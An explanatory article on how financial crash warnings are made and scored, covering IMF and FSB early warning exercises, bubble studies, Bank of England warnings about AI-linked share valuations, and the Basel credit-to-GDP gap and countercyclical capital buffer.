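# Financial crash warnings: official exercises, bubble forecasts and the effect of a warning on what it predicts

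## What a financial crash warning claims and how it is scored

A financial crash warning is a statement that an asset's price may soon fall far and fast, or that a country's banks may soon fail. Central banks, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), academic economists and a few physicists issue such warnings. Economists built formal early warning models after the emerging-market crises of the 1990s, and governments wanted better ones after the global crisis of 2008. Developers of artificial intelligence now run a comparable warning system, using tests meant to show when a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

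It is hard to tell whether any of these systems works. Crises are rare, so even a good indicator produces mostly false alarms, and people who hear a warning may act on it and change the outcome.

A crash is a large, fast fall in the price of an asset or market, while a financial crisis is widespread failure or rescue of banks, or a loss of access to credit. Either can happen without the other. US technology shares, for example, lost most of their value after March 2000 without a wave of bank failures. Much of the early work concerned a third kind of event, the currency crisis, in which a currency drops sharply or a central bank spends heavily to defend it.

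### What a complete warning contains

Readers can check a warning only if the forecaster specifies an event, a period, a probability and the threshold that triggered the warning. For example, a bank supervisor might give a 15% probability that banks holding a tenth of the country's deposits will fail or need rescue within 24 months, and explain that it issued the warning because credit growth had passed a level it set the year before. Most public warnings omit at least one of these.

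The first step in making a crash warning is to choose the event it predicts, and the choice depends on who will use the warning. *Anticipating the Next Crisis* (Ghosh, Ostry and Tamirisa, 2009) describes this choice as three IMF economists saw it just after the 2008 crisis. Models from the 1990s were designed to predict sudden stops in foreign capital flows, because these accompanied most emerging-market crises and helped the IMF anticipate when countries might ask it for loans. In advanced economies, crises were more likely to start in the financial sector. A model that predicts one event well may be useless for the other.

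A crash warning that sets no time period can never be proved wrong. William Goetzmann, a financial historian at Yale, gives an example in his chapter of the CFA Institute Research Foundation's *Financial Market History* (2016). Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese financial institution, doubled in 1602 while their yield halved, which looks like a bubble to a modern reader. An investor who sold in 1603 would have missed a 20-year boom and waited 80 years to be proved right, because prices did not return to their former level until 1683.

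The probability matters because a warning that a crash "may" happen is compatible with any outcome. The threshold (the indicator value at which the forecaster issues a warning) matters because it also determines when the forecaster stayed silent. Someone who collects only the warnings, or only the famous successes, cannot work out how often the same method would have raised a false alarm.

### Vulnerability, bubbles and dates

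A crash warning may claim that a system is vulnerable, that a bubble exists, or that a crash will come by a certain date. People often hear these different claims as the same message.

A claim of vulnerability describes the present state of the system. Ghosh and colleagues describe nearly every crisis as an underlying weakness plus a specific trigger. In Thailand in 1997, the weakness was companies' foreign debt and finance firms' exposure to property, and the triggers were worsening terms of trade and falling asset prices. In the United States in 2007, the weakness was a boom in credit and house prices under weak regulation, and the trigger was the collapse of the subprime mortgage market. Almost any event can be a trigger, from political turmoil to trouble in a neighbouring country. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that crises are unpredictable because their triggers are, and that early warning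 work should concentrate on finding the weaknesses without which crises are unlikely.

This division of labour is sensible, but it makes claims of vulnerability harder to score. A country can be vulnerable for years and recover without ever meeting a trigger, so the analyst who called it vulnerable may have been right even though no crisis followed. The only way to test such claims is in bulk, by checking whether crises are more common among the countries that analysts flagged than among those they did not.

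To call a price rise a bubble is to say that it cannot last. Economists usually mean that the price is above fundamental value, the worth of the income the asset will produce. Researchers who fit log-periodic curves to prices mean that the price is growing faster than exponentially, and they forecast a date for the bubble's end, with or without a crash. Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the view that markets are efficient, defined a bubble more strictly in his Nobel lecture, as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". By that definition, a price rise is a bubble only if somebody could have forecast the fall.

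A prediction that dates the crash is the boldest of the three claims and the easiest to check. It does not follow from either of the others. A bubble can deflate slowly, or keep growing long enough that the person who identified it loses a lot of money betting against it.

### The four outcomes of an alarm

Once the event, the period and the threshold are fixed, each country-year (one country observed for one year) falls into one of four groups. If the alarm sounds, the result is a right alarm when a crisis follows within the period and a false alarm when none does. If the alarm doesn't sound, the result is a missed event when a crisis follows and a correct silence when none does.

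In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 country-years, 40 precede a crisis, a base rate of 4%. An indicator gives a warning in 75% of those 40 and in 20% of the other 960.

| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 right alarms | 192 false alarms | 222 |
| No alarm | 10 missed events | 768 correct silences | 778 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The indicator catches three in four crises, but only 30 of its 222 alarms, or 13.5%, are right. Ordinary years outnumber pre-crisis years by 24 to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. For half of its alarms to be right at the same 75% catch rate, the indicator could sound in only about 3% of ordinary years.

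The indicator still has some value. The probability of a crisis is 4% overall, 13.5% after an alarm and 1.3% when there is no alarm. An alarm would give a finance minister reasonable grounds to order a closer inspection of the banks, but not to announce that a crisis was coming.

Simple accuracy is no help here because a useless rule can score higher than the indicator. The indicator is correct in 798 of the 1,000 years, while a rule of never sounding the alarm is correct in 960.

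Scoring warnings with this table also assumes that a warning does not affect the outcome. If banks respond to an alarm by cutting their lending, and this averts a crisis, the alarm counts as false.

### Measures of skill

The best-known way to build such an alarm is the signals approach, which Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) proposed in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*. They tracked economic variables one at a time and looked for unusual behaviour before crises. They treated a variable crossing its threshold as a signal that a currency crisis might come within 24 months, and set each threshold to balance the risk of many false signals against the risk of missing many crises. The variables with the best record included exports, the real exchange rate's deviation from its trend, the ratio of broad money to international reserves, output and share prices.

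The usual yardstick for this method is the noise-to-signal ratio. It is the share of ordinary periods in which the alarm sounds, divided by the share of pre-crisis periods in which it sounds:

noise-to-signal ratio = (false alarms ÷ all ordinary periods) ÷ (right alarms ÷ all pre-crisis periods)

For the indicator in the table, this ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.27, and lower is better. A ratio of 1 means that the alarm is just as likely to sound in calm times as before a crisis, so it is no help in predicting one. It does not mean that there are as many false alarms as correct ones. In the example, false alarms outnumber correct ones by more than six to one even though the ratio is only 0.27.

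The noise-to-signal ratio and the base rate together determine the chance that an alarm is right. Before the alarm, the odds of a crisis are 40 to 960, or 1 to 24. Dividing these odds by the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the same as multiplying them by 3.75, gives about 0.156 to 1, a probability of 13.5%. If crises followed 400 of the 1,000 country-years instead of 40, the same indicator would be right in 71% of its alarms.

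A lower noise-to-signal ratio can also mean missing more crises. Suppose the supervisor raises the threshold, so that the indicator now finds half of the pre-crisis years and sounds in 5% of the rest. That gives 20 right alarms and 48 false ones. The ratio improves from 0.27 to 0.10, and 29% of alarms are right, but the number of missed crises doubles from 10 to 20. Going back to the lower threshold would catch ten more crises but add 144 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if missing a crisis does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. Statistics cannot settle whether it does, because that depends on how much damage a crisis causes and what officials do when the alarm sounds.

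Any one threshold reflects such a judgement, so researchers often assess the indicator across all thresholds, using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They lower the threshold from the highest value to the lowest and plot, at each step, the share of pre-crisis periods correctly flagged against the share of ordinary periods wrongly flagged. The area under the curve is the probability that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen pre-crisis period than in a randomly chosen ordinary one, counting ties as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect indicator scores 1.

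If the indicator in the example could only be on or off, its area would be about 0.78. That is a respectable score, even though 86% of the indicator's alarms are false. The area does not depend on the base rate, and it averages over thresholds that no official would choose, such as one at which the alarm sounds in nine years out of ten.

Forecasts published as probabilities need another measure, since neither outcome refutes a forecast of 30%. The common one is the Brier, or quadratic, score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a crisis, 0 for none). A perfect score is zero. In the example, forecasting 4% for every country-year would score 0.0384. Forecasting 13.5% after each alarm and 1.3% otherwise would score 0.0358, only about 7% better.

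Tests of the signals approach have roughly matched what this arithmetic suggests. Hali Edison of the Federal Reserve extended the method and reported in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* that it did a fairly good job of anticipating some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 but had several weaknesses. A later review, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, summarizes her 2003 findings as showing that the method identifies vulnerability but has a high rate of false alarms and cannot give the exact timing of a crisis.

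### What happens after a boom

A bubble forecaster has to beat the base rate, which is how often the same kind of market falls by the same amount over the same length of time. In practice the standard should be higher, because forecasters usually call a bubble after a steep rise that everyone else has seen too. The fair comparison is with how often crashes follow steep rises in general.

Goetzmann measured this for national stock markets, using annual returns for some 40 countries. The data for most of the richer countries run from 1900 to 2014, and he included exchanges that wars and revolutions had closed. He defined a boom as a calendar year in which the market at least doubled, in real or dollar terms, and a crash as a fall of at least half, measured one or five years later.

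Goetzmann's result changed between drafts. In the December 2015 revision, *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) counted 58 doublings and gave a 6.9% chance of halving in the next year and 17.2% over five years. In the previous draft and the January 2016 revision, he counted 72, and in both abstracts he put the chance that a market gave back its gains at "about 10%". The difference apparently comes from how he adjusted the indices of the smaller markets for inflation and exchange rates. The published chapter, which is the latest version, also uses the count of 72.

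A boom roughly doubles the risk of a crash, but the risk remains low. In the year after their booms, three of those 72 markets (4.17%) halved, compared with 2.21% for all market-years, and six doubled again. The three that halved were Argentina in 1977, Austria in 1924 and Poland in 1994. After five years, 11 of the 72 (15.28%) were below half their level at the end of the boom year, compared with 6.31% for all five-year periods, and 19 (26.39%) had at least doubled again. A looser definition of a boom, a doubling over three years, includes the American booms that peaked in 1929 and 2000 and gives 460 overlapping episodes. In 4.57% of these the market halved within a year, and in 10.42% it had halved after five.

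The counts in the CFA Institute Research Foundation chapter can also be used to test whether a national market's doubling in one calendar year warns of a halving in the next. Of the 73 halvings in years for which a previous year's return exists, this alarm would have preceded three and missed 70. It would also have given 69 false alarms in the 3,235 other market-years. The noise-to-signal ratio is about 0.52, so the signal carries some information, but it would have missed nearly all the halvings.

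The five-year figure understates the losses an investor would have experienced, because Goetzmann compares the level at the end of the boom only with the level at the end of the fifth year. This leaves out markets that collapsed and recovered in between. Portugal's market doubled in 1980, lost 71% in the next three years and was back at 78% of its boom level by 1985. Finland's fell by more than half after 1999 and then partly recovered. Based on the year-end values in his table, he did not count seven such markets that were below half their boom level at some point. Adding them brings the total to 18 of 72, a quarter.

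In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) used a definition that catches such falls. They searched US industries, rather than whole countries, from 1928 to 2012 for every case in which shares returned at least 100% over two years, both outright and relative to the market, and at least 50% over five years. They found 40 cases, and counted a crash if the industry's shares fell 40% or more from any point within the next two years.

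"Bubbles for Fama" tests Fama's argument that returns after a big rise are not unusually low, and finds it mostly right. The 40 industries it studied gained another 7% on average in the next year, and over two years they neither gained nor lost, which matched the market. But 21 of the 40 crashed. Over two years, the industries that crashed lost 42% on average, while the other 19 gained 46%.

The chance of a crash rose steeply with the size of the boom. It was 20% after a two-year rise of at least 50%, 53% after a rise of at least 100%, and 80% after a rise of at least 150%, compared with 14% for any two-year period in any industry. Higher volatility does not explain the pattern, since after a 100% rise the chance of a further 40% gain over the risk-free return was only 18%.

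The timing of a crash was harder to predict. In the episodes that ended in a crash, prices peaked on average six months after the industry first met the definition, having risen another 30%. Computer hardware shares met it in March 1999 and more than doubled over the next 17 months before they fell. Healthcare shares met it in April 1978 and had no serious fall until 1981. A forecaster could have identified the industries that would crash with better than even odds and still have lost money by selling their shares short.

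These probabilities rest on few cases. A standard 95% interval around 53% would run from about 37% to 68% if the 40 booms were independent, but they are not, because four belong to the technology boom of the late 1990s and several more to 1928 and 1929. The 80% figure comes from 15 episodes. As an out-of-sample test, Greenwood and colleagues applied the same rule to sectors in other countries, which had not shaped the original result, and found 107 booms, of which 53 crashed. That rate is almost the same as in the United States, but the base rate abroad was 24%, so a boom doubled the risk of a crash there, compared with nearly quadrupling it in the United States. Many of the foreign booms also coincided with one another and with American ones.

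The gap between Goetzmann's 4% or 15% and this 53% is therefore smaller than it looks. Goetzmann's figures count entire national markets that had halved at fixed dates, while the 53% counts single industries that fell 40% from whatever peak they reached. In both studies, a boom multiplies the risk by between two and four relative to the study's own base rate. Quoting either study's figures without the definition can make booms look harmless or very dangerous.

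A forecaster who calls bubbles in US industries that have just doubled in this way must be right more than 53% of the time over two years to add anything to what the price chart already shows. Greenwood and colleagues found some features that help to distinguish the booms that crash from those that continue: rising volatility, new share issues, faster gains among younger companies, and a price path that steepens towards the end. Heavy trading did not help, because it was common in both groups. They tested many features on only 40 booms, so some would seem to work by luck, but at least five still predicted later returns after a correction for this. High volatility and share issuance also had predictive value in the foreign data.

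## Official warning exercises after 2008

The IMF already had a large warning system when the 2008 crisis began. Its economists regularly reviewed member countries' policies and twice a year published the *World Economic Outlook*, which covers growth, and the *Global Financial Stability Report*, which covers banks and markets. In April 2007 the *Outlook* forecast that world growth would "continue to be strong". In July 2008, two months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the message at a confidential session of the IMF's Executive Board was that "risks of a financial tail event have eased". A tail event is an unlikely one with very large effects.

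### What the IMF warned about before 2008

The IMF's own watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Office, examined whether the IMF had found the weaknesses that made the financial system fragile and had told its members about them. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), the office concluded that the IMF gave few clear warnings between 2004 and mid-2007. It did not fault the IMF for failing to predict when the crisis would come or how large it would be.

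In those years the IMF repeatedly warned members that the large US trade and payments deficit could end in a rapid fall in the dollar and a jump in interest rates. When the crisis came, investors instead bought dollars for safety, and world interest rates fell to new lows. Scored strictly, the dollar warning was a false alarm, and the IMF missed the banking crisis.

The *Global Financial Stability Report* did mention many of the risks that mattered, but only in general terms, without estimating their size, and its headline message was that large banks were sound. In April 2006, shortly before US house prices peaked, the IMF argued in both publications that a slowing housing market would do little harm to the financial sector, because few borrowers had defaulted in the past and lenders had sold many of the loans on as securities.

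Some people at the IMF saw the danger. Raghuram Rajan, then its chief economist, told a Federal Reserve conference in August 2005 that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The IMF put the speech on its website but did not follow it up in its work programme or main publications. Staff most often explained this to the evaluators by saying that colleagues considered such an event very unlikely. Iceland is a similar case. Its banks grew from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000%. One member of the Executive Board remarked that the country was functioning like a hedge fund, but the IMF's 2007 review called its medium-term prospects "enviable".

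The evaluators blamed groupthink, departments that did not talk to each other, and a belief that large advanced economies were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. Politics played some part. The US government declined repeated requests for a full IMF assessment of its financial sector. When the IMF estimated in April 2008 that losses could reach a trillion dollars, senior officials in some advanced economies called the figure alarmist.

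Since 2001 the IMF had also run an internal Vulnerability Exercise, which rated countries by their risk of crisis but covered only emerging markets. Some senior staff told the evaluators that it would have been uncomfortable to tell rich countries' governments that the IMF was adding them. Using data from September 2007, the exercise gave a medium or high rating to every emerging market that later asked for an IMF loan programme. This alone does not show skill, because rating every country medium or high would have produced the same result.

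In 2009 the IMF extended the exercise to advanced economies. Staff calculated that the new version, using data available in 2006, would have rated the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as at high risk of a financial crisis in 2007. But the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office pointed out that this was not an out-of-sample forecast, because staff had built the model after seeing the crisis.

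### How the Early Warning Exercise works

In late 2008 the finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, asked the IMF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to run a joint early warning exercise. The FSB is a body of central banks and financial regulators that took its present form in April 2009. The reason for the exercise, according to *Forewarned Is Forearmed*, a blog post by the IMF's second-in-command, John Lipsky (2010), was that analysts had seen separate danger signs before the crisis but nobody had combined them into a warning that governments could act on. The two bodies held a trial run in spring 2009 and have repeated the exercise twice a year since, at the spring and annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank.

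The exercise covers tail risks, while the IMF's regular publications cover more likely ones. According to the IMF factsheet *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023), the IMF generally covers the economy, government debt and their links to finance over the medium to long term, while the FSB covers regulation and supervision in the near term. The fullest account of the procedure is Robinson's *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis* (2014), a background paper written for the IMF's evaluation office and based on interviews with officials and staff.

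At the IMF, a small Early Warning Group drawn from several departments starts with a list of possible topics. It gathers ideas from investors and banks, sends missions to large financial centres, joins the chief economist's conference call with leading academics, and uses the results of the Vulnerability Exercise. The group settles the final topics with the first deputy managing director, who gives the presentation, and often makes important choices late to keep the content current. The draft does not go through the IMF's standard internal review.

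The FSB works through committees of its members. A group of analysts from national authorities examines a list of vulnerabilities, a standing committee reviews the findings, and its chair presents them.

No single model produces the warnings. The method for emerging markets, of which the IMF covered 49 in 2014, resembles the signals approach of the 1990s. Staff take 28 variables, such as public debt and banks' capital, and use past crises in which foreign capital stopped flowing to set a threshold for each. A current account deficit above 2.5% of GDP, for example, scores 1, and a smaller one scores 0. Staff choose the threshold that minimizes the percentage of crises missed plus the percentage of ordinary years with false alarms, then weight each variable by 100 minus that sum. An indicator that missed 25% of crises and gave false alarms in 20% of ordinary years would have a weight of 55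 before rescaling.

Adding the two percentages involves a judgement about how harmful a missed crisis is compared with a false alarm. At the 4% base rate used earlier, there are 24 ordinary years for every pre-crisis year, so giving the percentages equal weight counts a missed crisis as 24 times as harmful as a false alarm. That may be reasonable, but it would produce many false alarms.

For the 33 advanced economies, staff run models that give red, orange or green flags for areas such as banks, property prices and public finances. A country's overall rating is high if its number of flags is at least one standard deviation above the mean. Robinson notes that this makes the rating relative. If risks rose in every country at once, as they did in much of the rich world before 2007, the number of countries rated high might stay about the same.

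In both groups, and in a third exercise for low-income countries, the economists responsible for each country set the final rating. In summer 2013, their ratings matched the model's in two-thirds of the 145 countries that the three exercises covered. In the rest, they rated countries higher than the model as often as lower. The IMF has since revised the models, and the technical note *How to Assess Country Risk* (2021) describes a version based on machine learning.

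The IMF and the FSB present the Early Warning Exercise to the International Monetary and Financial Committee, the ministers and central bank governors who guide the IMF. Each seat on the committee may send two people, and staff and guests bring the number in the room to about 80. The Executive Board hears an oral briefing a week earlier, without documents. Committee members receive nothing in advance unless they have been chosen to open the discussion, and nobody takes formal minutes or reports the discussion afterwards. *Coordination Critical to Ensuring the Early Warning Exercise Is Effective* (Brooks, Clarke and colleagues, 2013), which draws on confidential interviews, reports that the IMF and the FSB have about 15 minutes each. It adds that the IMF colours countries green, amber or red, which can embarrass ministers whose country is red, and that the most powerful members talk more frankly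 over breakfast the next morning.

Lipsky explained the secrecy by saying that officials speak more candidly in private and that outsiders might mistake a tail risk for the IMF's main forecast. Officials also worry that a leak could move markets and so help cause the trouble it described.

### Why outsiders cannot score the exercise

The exercise is meant to find vulnerabilities early enough for governments to correct them. It does not give dates for crises and, according to the IMF factsheet, "does not attempt to predict crises".

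This is a defensible choice, given how poorly anyone predicts the timing of crises. But it means that nobody outside the IMF can fill in the table of right alarms, false alarms, missed events and correct silences. The IMF does not publish the warnings, and without a stated period, even someone who had them could not tell when one had failed. A warning that helped prevent a crisis would also be counted as a false alarm.

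The official aims are more ambitious than the disclaimer suggests. Robinson lists three: to identify vulnerabilities in time for corrective policies, to warn of imminent signs that a tail risk is about to materialise, and to rank policy recommendations by the probability and impact of each risk. The second aim requires a judgement about timing, and the third requires at least a rough probability. The IMF could keep a sealed record of these judgements and probabilities and publish it after some years, so that they could be scored without alarming anyone at the time.

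Tail risks are also harder to score because they are rare. Brooks and colleagues report that officials usually think of a tail risk as three or more standard deviations from the most likely outcome. If outcomes followed a bell curve, the chance of one this extreme in a given direction would be about 1 in 740. A forecaster who named five independent risks of that kind every six months, each for the following six months, would expect one to come true about every 74 years. The IMF picks less extreme risks because it believes that very remote ones lead to poor discussions. That should make its record easier to judge, but the record is not available.

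One warning is known in enough detail to check. In early 2013 the Early Warning Group considered what would happen when the US Federal Reserve began to withdraw the stimulus it had provided since the crisis. Most of the IMF's models implied that other countries would benefit, because the Federal Reserve would be responding to stronger US growth, but some staff feared that markets would overreact. The IMF predicted in the April *Outlook* that any rise in the extra interest that emerging markets pay would be limited and temporary. In that month's confidential presentation, the IMF told ministers to prepare for volatility, analysed a scenario in which US long-term interest rates rose more sharply than investors expected, and recommended policies to reduce the risk.

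On 22 May, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke's testimony to Congress set off turmoil in financial markets. Bond yields in emerging markets rose well beyond what standard models had predicted. This confirmed the confidential warning and showed that the published forecast had been too reassuring.

The warning was a success, but a small one. Ministers had about a month to act, which Robinson calls "rather late in the day", and the people who relied on the public forecast never heard it. It came in the ninth half-yearly exercise, counting the trial run, and outsiders do not know how many other risks the IMF presented in the first eight. A separate group of junior IMF staff had named the same danger in February, but as one of 19 tail risks, and a list that long has a fair chance of including whatever happens next.

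Robinson's paper also reproduces a related internal document, the IMF's matrix of global risks for September 2013, which rates 12 risks as high, medium or low. The two rated high were volatility from the end of monetary stimulus and a long period of slow growth in Europe. Bond market stress in Japan was rated medium, and a sustained fall in commodity prices was rated low. Japan's bond market stayed calm, while the price of oil fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2015. Neither outcome refutes its rating. Testing the ratings would require collecting many such lists and checking whether the high risks came true more often than the low ones. The IMF's published country reports repeat most of the matrix, so the data for such a test exist.

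### Criticism and reform

Brooks and colleagues at the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Canada, including the political scientist Bessma Momani, found six problems with the exercise. Officials disagreed about whether it should cover remote risks or impending ones. The IMF and FSB hardly coordinated, and one IMF employee said "zero would not be a bad approximation" of how much they did. The distance between the IMF in Washington and the FSB in Basel made this worse. The FSB had at most 40 full-time staff, while a single IMF department had 400. Consultation with outsiders was informal and limited. Finally, ministers had to absorb 30 minutes of complicated material without a document and then explain it at home.

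Later that year, Momani, Brooks and colleagues (2013) developed the argument, in *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise*, that the exercise had gained little from being run jointly. They proposed remedies including an FSB office in Washington and a short publication of the main findings.

The evidence for this criticism comes from a modest number of anonymous interviews, and some officials praised the coordination. But Robinson, who had better access, confirmed much of the criticism. He found the two presentations consistent but not integrated, and reported that the IMF and FSB had dropped their shared list of key risks in 2012, partly because it took a lot of work and often had little to do with what they ended up presenting. Ministers liked the meeting, mostly for the chance to hear their colleagues' views. Their own senior officials often knew little about it, and very few could name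 a policy that it had changed. His two concrete examples of its influence are a central bank governor who asked his staff to study one of the risks and a finance minister who used an idea in a speech.

Robinson argued that the IMF could publish more, because much of the analysis was not especially confidential and others were already discussing the same risks. He also proposed a briefing after each meeting and a small unit to bring together the IMF's nine separate risk exercises. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Response to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2014) concluded that the IMF had become better at warning since 2008. But many national authorities told the office that the system was too complex and had not warned clearly about key risks. The office recommended fewer and better integrated messages.

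In its 2023 factsheet, the IMF promises an "integrated perspective" with the FSB and says it follows up the findings in its regular work with countries. These statements respond to two of the main complaints, but a factsheet is weak evidence that practice has changed. The findings still go to senior officials in private.

### Public warnings in Europe

The European Union's equivalent body, the European Systemic Risk Board, can warn in public. It began work in January 2011 and brings together central bank governors and financial supervisors. It can address a warning to the whole union, a member state or a regulator, and can publish the warning if two-thirds of the votes cast are in favour.

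The board adopted a warning about the EU financial system as a whole on 22 September 2022 and published it a week later. Energy prices and interest rates were rising sharply after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The board identified three severe risks: that companies and households would struggle to pay their debts, that asset prices would fall sharply, and that bad loans and a weak economy would hurt banks. It said extreme outcomes had become more likely since the start of the year, and it asked banks and authorities to preserve or strengthen their defences.

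The next twelve months were turbulent outside the EU. The Bank of England had to buy government bonds in late September 2022 to stop a sell-off linked to pension funds, and in March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged a rescue of the bank Credit Suisse. Inside the EU, house prices fell in several countries, including Germany and Sweden, but share prices began to recover in autumn 2022, banks' profits rose with interest rates, and there was no general banking crisis.

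The board specified neither a period nor a threshold for the event it was warning about, so the warning can be scored in more than one way. It would be a false alarm if treated as a forecast of an EU banking crisis within a year, but could be called partly right if the fall in property prices counts. The board had also asked for action that would make a crisis less likely. Publication therefore solves only part of the problem with the IMF's exercise. It lets outsiders count the alarms and see what the authorities were worried about, but they still have to decide for themselves what would make a warning right or wrong.

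### Warnings about AI-linked shares

Since October 2025 officials have publicly warned several times about the shares of companies involved in artificial intelligence. The most detailed warnings come from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system. In October it wrote that share prices appeared "stretched", particularly for technology companies focused on AI, and that markets were exposed "should expectations around the impact of AI become less optimistic", according to Computing's *AI bubble heading for ‘market correction’ warns Bank of England*. The committee compared valuations on some measures with the peak of the dot-com bubble. According to the Scottish business group AGCC, it also noted that five companies made up nearly 30% of the S&P 500 index of large US companies, the highest share in half a century.

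In the same week, Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said that valuations were "heading toward levels we saw during the bullishness about the internet 25 years ago", and that a sharp fall could slow growth. Axios' *This central bank says what the Federal Reserve won't* (2025) contrasted these remarks with those of Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, who saw few signs of a financial bubble.

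The Bank of England said that if investors became less hopeful about AI, prices could fall sharply and the fall could spread to Britain. It did not say how likely this was, when it might happen, or how large a "sharp correction" would be. Greenwood and colleagues were more specific in their study of US industry booms, giving a percentage probability of a 40% fall within two years.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), completed in late June, that share prices had risen since December, especially for AI-related companies. Good earnings explained part of the increase, but some measures of valuation had become more stretched. The committee was now more worried about borrowing. Hedge funds had greatly increased their borrowing to invest in shares, and AI companies were raising debt at a pace that the committee called historically unprecedented.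 It warned that a loss of confidence could cause share prices to fall, and that forced selling by indebted investors might then make the fall worse.

Something like this happened within weeks, when AI and semiconductor shares fell sharply in July. Investors who had borrowed to buy shares closed their positions, which widened the swings, and some firms with concentrated holdings lost heavily. Key4biz's *AI, allarme bolla della Banca d’Inghilterra* reported that the committee, in its September assessment, found that trading had remained orderly and the trouble had not spread to core markets. The committee still considered valuations high and thought a larger disappointment about profits could cause a worse sell-off, with effects on government bonds.

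The July episode supports the committee's account of how borrowing would amplify a fall. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI shares are in a bubble, because a sharp fall that leaves valuations high is compatible with either view. It also doesn't settle whether the October warning was right, since someone could either count the July fall, nine months later, as the event it warned of or say that the event hasn't happened yet.

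*'Not everybody always wins'* (Dina, 2026) reported on 1 October that the Bank of England had counted about $450 billion of AI-related debt issued so far that year, and that its governor, Andrew Bailey, had again warned of market shocks. In remarks published on 9 November, Bailey said that AI investment was helping the British economy but could threaten financial stability if markets overvalued the returns, profits arrived late or the public lost trust in the technology (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*).

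## The credit-to-GDP gap and the capital buffer tied to it

The credit-to-GDP gap is the ratio of private credit to GDP minus that ratio's estimated long-run trend. Outsiders can check its accuracy more easily than that of any other official early-warning indicator, because the formula, the alarm thresholds and most of the data are public. When the gap is large, supervisors consider requiring banks to hold more capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

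Lending booms have often ended in banking crises, and the gap measures how unusual the current boom is for the country. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe first showed in 2002 that it gave useful warnings. They worked at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which does research for the central banks that own it. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that meets at the BIS, wrote the gap into Basel III, its new international capital rules. The EU put the committee's guidance into law in 2013 (European Systemic Risk Board recommendation, 2014).

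### How the gap is calculated

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out the calculation:

gap = (credit ÷ GDP × 100) − trend

Credit here means all the debt of households and non-financial companies, whether they borrowed from banks, bond investors or lenders abroad. It excludes government debt and lending between financial firms. The committee preferred this broad measure partly because it predicted banking trouble much better than a narrow one.

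The trend comes from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard way to separate the slow movement of a series from its swings. The filter draws a smooth curve through the history of the ratio. The curve should stay close to the data but bend as little as possible, so the calculation finds the trend that minimizes

sum of (ratio − trend)² + λ × sum of (quarterly change in the trend's slope)²

The smoothing parameter λ (lambda) sets the penalty for bends in the trend. When λ is zero, the trend matches the ratio exactly, and as λ grows, the trend approaches a straight line. Economists who study business cycles in quarterly data normally use 1,600. The Basel Committee uses 400,000, which is roughly 1,600 × 4⁴ and suits credit cycles four times as long as business cycles.

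The committee also requires a one-sided filter. Each quarter, the analyst fits a new curve using only the data up to that quarter and keeps only the curve's last point. This makes tests on past crises fairer, since a supervisor in 2006 could not have known the figures for 2009.

The guidance gives British figures for the third quarter of 2007, when depositors began a run on the bank Northern Rock. Private credit was £2,078 billion and GDP was £1,382 billion, a ratio of 150.3%. The trend was 136.3%, so the gap was 14 percentage points.

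Lof and Jylhä (2019), in *Mind the Basel Gap*, found that the gap is almost equivalent to a much simpler measure, the change in the credit ratio over the previous 16 quarters. In the British data, that four-year change grew from 15 points in early 2005 to 44 in early 2009, while the gap grew from 3 to 24. The gap is smaller because the trend already allows for some growth, but the two measures rise together. In practice, a large gap means that debt has grown unusually fast relative to income over about four years.

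### From the gap to a capital requirement

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks build up during credit booms and can use when losses arrive. Supervisors express it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, the total of a bank's loans and investments after counting riskier ones more heavily. The Basel guide sets it at zero when the gap is 2 percentage points or less and at 2.5% when the gap is 10 or more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

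buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 is halfway between the thresholds and gives a buffer of 1.25%. A bank with €400 billion of risk-weighted assets, all of them loans in that country, would need another €5 billion of capital. If half its lending were in a country with no buffer, it would need €2.5 billion, because each bank applies an average of national rates weighted by where it lends.

The committee chose the lower threshold so that the gap would cross it two to three years before a crisis, since supervisors give banks up to a year to raise the capital. It chose the upper one so that the buffer would have been at its maximum before major crises such as Japan's in the 1990s and the American one of 2007. Because both thresholds are in percentage points of GDP, the guide is more lenient where debt is low. A 10-point rise in the ratio means 20% more credit if the ratio starts at 50%,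 but only 5% more if it starts at 200%.

In Britain the guide would have worked well before the crisis. The gap passed 2 in the third quarter of 2004, three years ahead, and reached 10 two years later. But the gap kept rising after the crisis began and stood at 23.8 in early 2009, because GDP was falling while credit was still growing. Anyone following the formula would have kept the buffer at its maximum just when banks needed to use it. The committee therefore tells authorities to use their own judgement about when to release the buffer, which they can do with immediate effect, and to act promptly.

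The buffer's main purpose is to protect banks so that they can keep lending in a crisis. The committee describes any slowing of the boom as a "positive side benefit". The buffer could therefore fully succeed without preventing any crises.

### The predictive record

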